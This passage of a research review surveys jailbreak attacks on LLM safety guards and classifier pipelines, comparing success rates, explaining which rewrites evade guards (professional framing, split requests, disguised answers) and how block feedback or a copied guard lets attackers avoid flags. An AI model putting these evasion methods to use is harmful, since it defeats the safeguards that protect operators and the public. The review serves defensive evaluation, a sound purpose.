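With all eight defences in place, PAIR and TAP each kept a success rate above 15%, while the template failed completely. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the prompts are. Attacks that start from a known template produce similar prompts that are easy to recognise, whereas PAIR and TAP write natural text that differs from one question to the next. The attack that was strongest without defences also starts from a template, and Prompt Guard alone cut its success rate from 87% to 0%.

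Success rates varied widely between disguises, so an average across them would be misleading. Base64 and Zulu hide a request's words but make it obviously odd, and they work only if the chat model can decode them. Base64 succeeded on 49% of questions against GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and on 15% or less against the other seven chat models. A more capable chat model can decode more disguises, so a small guard in front of it may fail to decode a message that the chat model can.

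DrAttack was the most resistant attack in the table. It breaks a request into parts and replaces revealing words with harmless-looking ones, so the result is still readable English. Each part looks harmless alone, so a guard has to combine them to recognize the request. A guard that reads the chat model's answer doesn't have to do this if the answer states the forbidden content openly.

Chu and colleagues probably tested the defences on finished prompts. None of the 16 attacks did better with a defence than without one, in any of the nine settings (each of the eight defences alone, and all eight together). If the searches had been repeated against each defence, chance alone should have raised a few of the success rates. An attacker who saw which prompts were blocked could have given up on templates at once and spent the remaining attempts on something closer to DrAttack.

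The success rates of PAIR and TAP also include questions that needed no rewriting. With no attack or defence, the chat models answered 42% of the forbidden questions overall, and at least 78% in each of six of the 16 categories, including political activities and adult content. Guards may permit many of these questions too, because their policies don't cover them or the answers are mild. To attribute the remaining 16% and 19% to skilful rewriting, we would need to know how often the original questions get through the same eight defences.

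### Professional framing and new prompts

Young's benchmark divides its 1,445 prompts into 21 categories, so professional framing can be compared with other kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of harmful prompts labelled safe, averaged over the guards.

| Category | Prompts | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Business framing | 28 | 87.3% |
| Research framing | 47 | 73.8% |
| Social engineering | 10 | 82.2% |
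| Jailbreaks embedded in longer tasks | 10 | 81.1% |
| Public jailbreaks, first collection | 401 | 45.9% |
| Public jailbreaks, second collection | 299 | 45.0% |
| Direct requests from JailbreakBench | 100 | 7.8–24.4% |

Young wrote the prompts in the first four rows for the study. The guards missed most of them, although they contain none of the elaborate role-play typical of public jailbreaks. A plausible professional reason seems to work better than an elaborate trick, perhaps because the guards were trained on many tricks.

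The study's most striking result is that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The public set includes at least 500 harmless prompts, which also count toward accuracy, while almost all the new prompts are harmful. The totals show that this difference did not exaggerate the drop.

Qwen3Guard flagged about 90% of the 800 public harmful prompts but only 29% to 36% of the 135 new ones. These rates follow from its overall results. It flagged 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. The new set also has 10 harmless prompts, and the guard classified 49 of the set's 145 prompts correctly, so it flagged between 39 and 49 of the new harmful prompts. That leaves between 718 and 728 flagged public ones.

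Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's training data may have included some of the public prompts, but acknowledges that a difference in style could also explain the drop. A third possibility is that the new prompts concern subjects that the guard's policy doesn't cover. Many of the business prompts are about corporate espionage, for instance, and a guard whose categories cover violence, weapons or hate may correctly label them safe. Unlike GAP's table, the benchmark doesn't pair each rewrite with a direct version of the same request, so it can't separate the effect of the framing from that of the subject.

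Some labels are also open to dispute. One prompt that Young gives as an example of an attack asks how organisations protect themselves against social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information. It reads like a question from someone who wants to prevent such attacks, but passing it counts as a miss for the guard. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, but they could all have been too strict.

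Young recommends judging guards by how well they handle new prompts, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B may therefore be better choices. They were about 50% accurate on the new prompts, the best results in the study. But they correctly passed only 66% and 64% of harmless prompts, so part of their success may come from flagging many prompts whether or not they are harmful. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B scored 47% on the new prompts and passed 88% of harmless ones. With only 145 new prompts, its gap of three or four percentage points behind the two leaders could easily be chance, so most operators would be better off with this guard.

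Two guards also sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that detection rates don't capture. Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the harmful material requested. Young thinks certain prompts make the guards revert to their original training as chat assistants. An operator can limit the damage by treating any output other than a valid verdict as a block.

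### Guards that check the answer

*CourtGuard* tested guards on chat models' answers to nine sets of prompts, most of them produced by jailbreak attacks, including PAIR, TAP and DrAttack. Three people labelled every answer using a safety policy published by MLCommons, an industry consortium. About 41% of the answers were harmful, judging by the reported rates.

*CourtGuard* also introduces a guard of the same name, which bases its verdicts on written policy. It retrieves the three most relevant passages from the policy documents. One model then argues that the answer breaks the policy, and another defends the answer, for example by citing exceptions for research or education. A judge model rates the threat from 1 to 3 on two scales, one for breaches of the policy and one for practical harm. If the ratings add up to 5 or 6, the verdict is "unsafe".

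| Guard | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.5% | 14.1% | 0.056 |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning without a written policy | 78.6% | 21.0% | 0.751 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 78.8% | 16.6% | 0.776 |
| WildGuard | 94.2% | 15.4% | 0.869 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 90.1% | 6.9% | 0.900 |
| CourtGuard, one round of debate | 95.7% | 10.9% | 0.904 |

CourtGuard used gpt-oss-20b for all its roles in this test, so its lead over the same model without a written policy shows the combined benefit of the policy and the debate. The policy probably matters more than the debate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which uses a written policy but no debate, had almost the same F1 score as CourtGuard, and a second round of debate slightly lowered CourtGuard's score. Both guards also had an advantage over the others because the human labels followed a policy that these two guards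 had been given.

ShieldGemma's result is too poor to be a fair measure of the guard. It flagged harmless answers four times as often as harmful ones, whereas random guessing would flag both equally often. In Young's test, the same model flagged 32% of harmful prompts and only 4% of harmless ones. An unsuitable input format could explain the poor result, since Young found that the accuracy of the smaller ShieldGemma 2B varied from 49% to 69% depending on its instruction template. ShieldGemma's F1 score below 0.20 on TAP's prompts, mentioned earlier, deserves the same caution.

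The guards' measured errors depend on the labels here too. When *CourtGuard*'s verdicts disagreed with the labels in public benchmarks, the researchers found several answers that human labellers had marked safe although they broke the written policy. If a guard flags such an answer, its correct verdict is counted as a false positive. Young's dubious attack prompts cause the opposite error, so labelling mistakes can make a guard look too strict or too lenient.

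The attacks in this collection were designed to make a chat model answer, and output guards recognise clear, complete answers most easily. An attacker who saw the guard's verdicts would also have a reason to make the answer look harmless, for instance by asking for it in code or as part of a story. High detection rates on the existing answers are weak evidence that a guard would catch these disguised ones.

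## Layered and deployed classifier systems

Companies that want to prevent serious misuse often place one guard on a chat model's input and another on its output. A rewritten request must then pass the input guard, get the target model to answer, and produce an answer that passes the output guard. If one stage stops the request, the attacker doesn't learn whether the later stages would have stopped it too.

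### What a block reveals

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, examined pipelines of this kind for the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Let $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ be the scores from the two guards, and $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ their thresholds. For a prompt $x$ and a target model $M$, the pipeline returns

$$p(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } f_{\text{in}}(x) < t_{\text{in}} \text{ and } f_{\text{out}}(M(x)) < t_{\text{out}}, \\ \text{a refusal} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

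What the attacker can learn from a refusal depends on how far the pipeline exposes its parts.

| Access | What the attacker can observe | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Each component's response to any text | The operator uses an open guard or also offers its guard as a separate service |
| Semi-separable | The pipeline's response, and which component blocked | Error messages or delays differ between components |
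| Inseparable | Only the pipeline's response | All refusals look alike |

Access to each component can also be black-box, which shows only whether a guard accepted the text, or white-box, which exposes its scores and internals. McKenzie and colleagues consider semi-separable black-box access the realistic case. At the time of their tests, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and they could infer the same for OpenAI's GPT-5. In the conference version of the study, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) call a fully opaque pipeline "probably unrealistic", because an attacker can usually tell which component refused. A guard may always return the same message, while a chat model words its refusals differently each time.

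Suppose an assistant must not give cake recipes and an attacker model sends it 100 rewrites of a request for one. The input guard blocks 80, the target model refuses 12, the output guard withholds 6 answers, and 2 recipes get through. If all refusals look alike, each result carries an average of 0.14 bits of information. If the attacker can tell the four outcomes apart, the average is 0.98 bits, about seven times as much. Distinct outcomes also identify the component that the next rewrite has to get past, information the attacker model didn't have in Mehrotra and colleagues' test of TAP with Llama Guard.

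Operators need the same breakdown to understand their own systems. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counts four outcomes for each set of prompts: input blocked, refused by the target model, output blocked and answered. The guard in that study blocks prompts with high scores and checks the answers to those with intermediate scores. The breakdown showed that most refusals of harmless prompts came from the guard rather than the target model. However, the breakdown is accurate only if refusals are identified correctly. Without the guard, a keyword search recorded three refusals of harmless prompts, but one was a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

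### Persuasion against six pipelines

McKenzie and colleagues first measured how well ordinary attacks work on pipelines. The target model was Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode turned off. Each pipeline used the same guard for the input and the output, and the output guard received only the answer. Four of the six guards were existing open guard models. The other two were general chat models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers prompted to act as guards using instructions and a few worked examples (few-shot prompting), with no further training.

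The researchers set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless prompts. They call this rate impractically high for most applications, so the test favours the defence. But some of the harmless prompts came from a collection of prompts that chat models often refuse by mistake, so the same thresholds would probably block less than 15% of ordinary traffic.

In the persuasion attack, GPT-4 rewrote each request up to 40 times using five techniques, such as appeals to logic or authority. It wrote each version independently rather than refining earlier ones. A second attack made 200 attempts, rewording requests and placing them inside templates. A third made 1,000 attempts, changing characters at random.

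An attack counted as successful on a request if any attempt obtained an answer that GPT-4o rated as fully convincing and fully specific. GPT-4o received the original request but not the rewrite.

The general requests were 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, which covers subjects such as illegal goods, hate and disinformation. The plainly harmful ones came from ClearHarm, a collection of weapons-related requests that have no legitimate use. The table gives success rates in percent, first for the general requests and then for the plainly harmful ones.

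| Guard on both sides | Persuasion | Templates | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 / 99 | 76 / 100 | 25 / 62 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57 / 84 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47 / 77 | 1 / 42 | 0 / 3 |
| WildGuard | 41 / 64 | 4 / 100 | 0 / 4 |
| Qwen3, few-shot | 33 / 1 | 20 / 9 | 3 / 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 / 13 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Gemma 2, few-shot | 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

On general requests, persuasion was the most successful attack against every guarded pipeline, although templates worked better on the unguarded model. Against the Gemma 2 guard, persuasion succeeded on 12% of general requests but on none of the plainly harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that persuasion exploits dual use. Many general requests have both innocent and harmful purposes, so a rewrite can make the request look benign and draw an answer that reads like responsible advice. A request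 with no innocent purpose is much harder to disguise.

The explanation fits some guards better than others. Without a guard, persuasion succeeded on 65% of general requests and 99% of plainly harmful ones, so a fair comparison should adjust for how readily the target model answered. As a share of those rates, success fell from 18% on general requests to 0% on plainly harmful ones with the Gemma 2 guard, from 51% to 1% with the Qwen3 guard, and from 37% to 13% with ShieldGemma. It hardly changed with Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, which apparently missed persuasive rewrites whether or not the request had an innocent purpose.

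The few-shot guards' instructions, which are to ignore the user's stated purpose and consider only whether the information would help someone cause harm, may explain part of the difference. In one published example of a plainly harmful request, persuasion lowered the Gemma 2 guard's score only from 1.0000 to 0.9998. But ShieldGemma also did fairly well, so these instructions can't be the whole explanation. Its result here also strengthens the suspicion that an unsuitable setup caused its very poor results in *CourtGuard*.

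The results give operators a reason to test a general chat model with a carefully written policy before choosing a specialised guard. They don't show that Gemma 2 would do as well at a practical refusal rate. In the published example, its thresholds were about 0.05 for prompts and 0.01 for answers, so it flagged even text that it scored as very unlikely to be harmful. The attacker model also had no chance to revise a rewrite after a block.

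### Making a block less informative

A staged attack of another type later succeeded on 71% of the plainly harmful requests against the Gemma 2 pipeline, and on 33% in a version designed for attackers who can't tell which component blocked them. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend that operators hide the source of a block. When a guard blocks a message, the target model can write the refusal so that the wording doesn't show which component was responsible. The operator can also run every prompt through all the stages, even after an early block, so that response times don't reveal which stage blocked it.

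Both measures have drawbacks. Running every stage uses computing power on prompts the system has already rejected, and uniform refusals make it harder for legitimate customers to find out why a harmless request failed.

McKenzie and colleagues also advise companies not to release their guards, or close variants of them, as open models or separate services, because attackers could practise on them. They suggest training guards on private data or building them from unpublished models, so that attacks developed on public guards are less likely to work against them. A company that uses Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard unmodified can't follow this advice, but it can still keep its thresholds and policy text private.

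An attacker who can't tell what blocked a request still learns that it was blocked. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that needed only this flagged-or-not feedback to beat two deployed classifier systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The tests used accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. UK AISI recommends monitoring traffic for suspicious patterns across many messages, since a classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't detect a search for weaknesses that spans many. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

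### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, which had an input guard and an output guard that checked the answer as the target model wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

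For this generation, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports robustness to human attackers and a low refusal rate, but for different versions of the system. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people but refused too many harmless requests. The other version increased refusals only slightly and was tested on synthetic attacks, where it was about as robust as the prototype.

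Further testing exposed a weakness in judging prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers split requests into harmless-looking pieces or had the target model disguise its answers, some of which made sense only when read with the prompt. The disguises also made the answers worse, and two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. A classifier can therefore reduce harm even when an attacker gets past it, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that others may lower accuracy less.

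Anthropic's solution was a transcript guard, which Cunningham and colleagues call an exchange classifier. They then reduced the compute it required by adding a lighter first stage that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the target model's internal activations, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier.

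This arrangement, known as a cascade, blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker needs to get past only one of them. When guards run in series and each can block a message, the attacker must get past them all. In an invented example with independent errors, the cheap guard detects 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 10% of harmless ones, while the strong guard detects 90% and flags 0.5%. In series, they would block 99.5% of harmful exchanges and 10.5% of harmless ones, compared with 85.5% and 0.05% in a cascade. A cascade therefore saves money and blocks fewer harmless exchanges, but its first stage must miss very few harmful ones.

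Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by inviting people to attack them with eight dangerous questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack obtained answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer graded under their rubric as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
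|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Transcript guard | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system, with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the transcript guard were as vulnerable as the separate guards, it would still have two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Queries are also an imperfect measure of effort, because one skilled person may need far fewer than another. Like the query counts, the time people needed suggests that the transcript guard is harder to attack. The four attacks that got all eight questions answered against the separate guards took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only one against the transcript guard took 100 hours.

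Anthropic states that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning that no attack obtained answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. That is a demanding standard for a universal jailbreak, and the one high-risk vulnerability still yielded answers to at least six of the questions. Bounty participants found no such jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme later found some with automated tools and considerable effort. Similar experts might also do better against the final system than the bounty participants did.

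The evidence on harmless traffic is stronger. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% more computation.

### OpenAI's layers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination of defences for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. The model's own refusals come first, followed by safety classifiers and by later checks that can lead OpenAI to act against an account. Some of the classifiers read the model's internal activations. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

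These refusal rates describe the target model, not the guards. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also leave out the production classifiers. In one test, attackers adapt over several turns, and Astra passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in all $n$. This is much harder than an average refusal rate suggests, since a model that refused each attempt with an independent probability of 91.5% would refuse all ten of ten attempts only 41% of the time.

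OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. This could disrupt a refinement loop, because earlier results may no longer apply to the system the attacker faces. Most published loops have been run only against guards whose behaviour stays fixed throughout the search.

### Evidence of use outside research

None of these publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI documents a real offender using a refinement loop against a deployed guard. The attacks they describe came from researchers, invited testers and the companies' own attacker models. Expert testers beat Anthropic's two-stage cascade with automated tools, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the tools rewrote prompts in response to blocks.

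In its system card, OpenAI says it expects people to seek dangerous biological and chemical help mainly through persistent probing, and it lists repeated attempts and reusable jailbreaks among the cyber threats. These are assumptions that guided the design of its defences, not reports of observed attacks.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that offenders don't use refinement loops. A company can see a series of similar prompts without knowing whether a person or an attacker model wrote them. It may also have good reason not to publish what it finds, and OpenAI says it withholds safeguard details that could help attackers.

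## How queries are counted and compared

A refinement loop calls several models, and studies differ in which of those calls they count as queries. Chao and colleagues put "twenty queries" in the title of their paper on PAIR, but they also report that it needed several dozen on another set of requests.

### Four counts for one search

The calls go to the target model, the guard, the attacker model and the judge. Suppose an attacker uses a search like TAP to get a cake recipe from an assistant with an input guard. As in Mehrotra and colleagues' runs, each surviving prompt gets four revisions, and one judge model handles both the off-topic checks and the grading. (The numbers are invented.)

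| Round | Attacker calls | Off-topic checks | Guard calls | Blocked | Target calls | Answers graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 48 | 48 | 35 | 22 | 13 | 13 |

The search ends in the third round, when one answer contains the recipe. A study would report 13 queries if it counted only the target model's answers, and 157 if it counted every call to any model, including 61 to the judge model.

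Other totals are just as defensible. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes blocked messages, so its total would be all 35 messages the attacker has sent the assistant. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) adds attacker calls to target calls and leaves out the judge, which would make 61 here. Its average of 26.4 queries for TAP isn't directly comparable with the averages of 16 to 29 that Mehrotra and colleagues found on GPT-4 models, because theirs cover only calls to the target.

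The calls also differ in price. Anyone can run an open guard such as Llama Guard on their own computer, where each extra verdict costs little more than electricity. Calls to a commercial target model cost money, and the provider limits their number. An attacker with a copy of the assistant's guard could discard the 22 prompts that it blocks and send only the other 13. The search would be the same, but the operator would see about a third as many messages and no blocks. The copy must match the original in version, threshold and policy text, which is another reason to keep those private.

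Query counts may leave out work done before the search. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, lists average queries and tokens for several attacks, but for one of them it omits the queries used to prepare the prompt template. Trained attackers and GAP's shared memory raise the same problem, since both rely on calls made during training or for earlier requests.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) converts all calls into computation instead of choosing between the counts. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ arithmetic operations to process $L$ tokens, and the paper adds up the operations of the target, the attacker model and the judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR reached a success rate of 97% after ten queries and a set of fixed templates reached 94%, but PAIR needed about 70% more computation to reach 50%.

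He and colleagues object that outsiders can't measure the computation of a closed model. They also point out that the resources aren't interchangeable. An attacker who has reached a provider's limit can't get more calls by buying more processors. Separate counts therefore seem more useful than a single total for attacks on deployed systems, though the total helps a tester who runs every model on the same machines.

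### What an average leaves out

Many studies report the average number of queries per successful attack, which leaves out the queries used in failed attacks. In one test, He and colleagues gave TAP up to 100 target calls for each of 200 HarmBench requests against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. TAP succeeded on 45 requests, so an average over successes would leave out the other 155. The average over all 200 was 85.7 calls, with each failed request counted as 100.

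By these figures, the 45 successful searches took about 36 calls each. Dividing all the calls by the number of successes gives 381, more than ten times as many. An attacker can't tell in advance which searches will succeed, so 381 is the better estimate of how many calls each success takes. For someone who wants the answer to one particular request, the average of 86 calls per search is too low, because the 155 failed searches might have needed far more than 100 calls.

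An average over successes can also make a better guard look worse. Suppose one request gets through after five attempts and another after 50, for an average of 27.5. If a new guard stops the second request, the average falls to five.

Studies don't always make clear whether they average queries over all requests or only over successful ones. *Graph of Attacks* (2025), which presents a different algorithm from GAP, describes its measure as the queries needed for successful jailbreaks, but its formula divides by the total number of requests. *JailbreakBench* reports an average of 88 queries for PAIR on a model where it never succeeded, so that average must include failures.

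### How success grows with more attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has an independent probability $p = 0.02$ of success, the chance of at least one success is 33% after 20 attempts, 64% after 50 and 98% after 200, even though the attack does not improve from one attempt to the next.

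Real requests differ in difficulty, which slows the rise in the average success rate as attempts increase. The table compares two invented collections of requests, each with an average success rate of 2% for one attempt. In the first, every request has that rate. In the second, a fifth of the requests have a rate of 8% and the rest have 0.5%.

| Attempts per request | Equal difficulty | Mixed difficulty |
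|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 24% |
| 50 | 64% | 37% |
| 200 | 98% | 71% |

After 50 attempts, nearly all the easy requests in the mixed collection have succeeded. Further progress depends on hard requests that succeed once in 200 attempts, so the curve flattens, although each request still follows the formula.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed data from repeated attacks with 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average success rate approached 100% much more slowly, because a few requests had an extremely low chance of success on each attempt. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

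A tester who can afford only a small number of attempts can use the spread in difficulty to predict the result of a larger attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $R(n)$ is the success rate with $n$ attempts per request, their estimate for a larger number $N$ is

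$$R(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1 - R(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The tester estimates $\alpha$ from the number of successes on each request. A low $\alpha$ means that many requests are very hard. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% for 1,000 attempts. When Feng and colleagues predicted results for 1,000 attempts from 100, the average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract and 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

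The formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply directly to PAIR or TAP. Success should rise faster than the formula predicts if the attacker model learns from its failures, and more slowly if it starts to repeat itself.

A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, 100 refusals will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, in their original wording. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted at least one success on every request, while a language model with a stricter rubric did so on half of them. Neither judge counted any successes when each request was sent only once.

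Repetition alone can nearly match elaborate attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 forbidden questions to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a setting that makes the answers highly random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. Chu and colleagues' best attack on that model reached 88%, under a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack that uses many attempts show that it beats simple repetition.

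They also criticise an earlier comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for its rival, because the first method had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the rival had one. With 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance of success on each attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

The ranking of two attacks can reverse when their budgets are made more similar. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, a rewriting loop with up to 25 answers per request beat a fictional template with a single answer by 32 percentage points. When both had at most five answers, the template won by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues also cut the loop from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the change.

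### Eleven attacks with the same number of target calls

The August 2026 study by He and colleagues is the broadest comparison of this kind. They gave each of 11 attacks the same maximum number of target calls and recorded the success rate after each call. Calls that were refused or blocked counted towards the limit, as did calls made during an attack's warm-up phase. They counted attacker calls separately and left judge calls out of both totals.

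Three of the attacks use handwritten templates: DeepInception (fiction), CipherChat (encodings) and CodeAttack (programming tasks). Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in a request. The other seven (PAIR, TAP, ReNeLLM, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN-Turbo and Rainbow Teaming) used Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model in the main tests. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o, and Llama Guard 4 was the judge.

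The table gives success rates for five of the attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, averaged over the five targets.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
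| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

TAP leads Best-of-N up to ten calls, ties with it at 30 and trails it by seven points at 100. Among the eight attacks without fixed templates, PAIR is last after one call, third after five and sixth after 100. CodeAttack, which uses eight templates and no attacker model, succeeded on 91.2% of requests. Only ReNeLLM matched or exceeded that rate with 100 calls among the other attacks in the table. When He and colleagues resampled the requests to check the results' stability, the broad pattern held, but some of the smaller gaps could have been chance.

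PAIR's success rate rises too fast early on for its attempts to be independent and equally good. If each attempt had a 0.8% chance of success, five attempts would have reached about 4% instead of 29.8%. The later prompts must have been much better than the first, either because the attacker model learned from the answers or because its opening prompt was unusually weak.

Attacks that need few target calls can need many attacker calls. On the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with one target call per request, but used an average of 17.5 attacker calls to do so. PAIR needed up to 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls. PAIR would therefore cost less for someone who pays for the attacker model and has free access to the target, while ReNeLLM would suit someone whose access to the target is limited.

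He and colleagues didn't put a guard in front of any target, so the ranking may not hold for guarded systems. ReNeLLM's lead is especially doubtful because the attack favours rewrites that a guard recognises as harmful. It checks each rewrite with Qwen3Guard and has the attacker model try again if the guard labels the rewrite safe. ReNeLLM also places the rewrites inside another task, which might hide them from an input guard, but the study didn't test that.

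The judge affects the results too. On gpt-oss-20b, TAP succeeded on 56% of requests within 100 calls when Llama Guard 4 was the judge, but on 60% within 20 calls when GPT-4o was. A success rate can't fall as the same search makes more calls, so the difference must come from the judges or from variation between runs.

The ranking changed again on newer models. With 20 target calls and GPT-4o as judge, ReNeLLM and TAP each succeeded on about 35% of requests, averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Best-of-N succeeded on 7%, and ReCode, which He and colleagues designed themselves, succeeded on 70%.

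### When a blocked message costs more

ReCode's results on Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why blocked calls should be counted separately. The attack rewrites a request, changes some characters and places the result inside a programming task. The service providing access to the model marked some calls as blocked by a content filter. He et al. used 100 requests to compare the full attack with a version that omits the programming task. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

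| Version | Successes | Target calls | Share blocked | Calls per success | Blocked calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 46 | 1,580 | 40.4% | 34 | 14 |
| No programming task | 57 | 1,198 | 15.1% | 21 | 3 |

The simpler version needed about 40% fewer calls per success but had nearly 80% fewer blocked calls. That difference matters if the provider suspends accounts after repeated blocks, since a message that passes carries little risk for the attacker by comparison.

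In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr first made this argument about attacks on image classifiers, such as filters for sexual content. The classifier flagged at least half of the queries from every existing attack they tested, and up to 84%. Their own attacks made fewer flagged queries but sometimes hundreds of times as many unflagged ones. Because the consequences of a flag vary between services, they recommend reporting both the total number of queries and the number flagged.

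In June 2025, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, extended the idea to any ratio between the two costs. If an unflagged query costs 1 and a flagged query costs $c$, then

$$\text{total cost} = c \cdot N_{\text{flagged}} + N_{\text{unflagged}}.$$

On the social network X, for example, an account can make 2,400 posts a day and loses access after roughly five to ten violations. With a limit of ten violations, an attack that has half its posts flagged would lose an account after about 20 posts. An attack that avoids most flags can also use up many accounts if it needs too many posts. With 100 flagged posts and a million unflagged ones, it would use up ten accounts through violations and about 400 through the daily limit, if the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches a limit.

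In this example, ten flags or 2,400 posts use up one account, so $c$ is 240 and each flagged message counts as much as 240 unflagged ones. This weighting makes a private copy of the guard much more valuable in the invented search for a cake recipe. Without the copy, the attacker sends 35 messages, 22 of them flagged, for a weighted total of 5,293. With it, the attacker sends 13 messages, none flagged, for a total of 13. The copy reduces the number of messages by less than two-thirds but the weighted total by more than 99%.

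Salmani and colleagues' search methods are harder to apply to text. An image attack can move gradually from an unflagged image towards a flagged one to find where the classifier's label changes. The usual method tests the midpoint, which the classifier flags about half the time. Salmani and colleagues test a point nearer the unflagged image, so they get fewer flags. When a flagged query counts as much as 1,000 unflagged ones, the usual method's weighted total is about 2.5 times theirs. Two prompts have no such continuous path between them, so only this way of weighting queries carries over directly.

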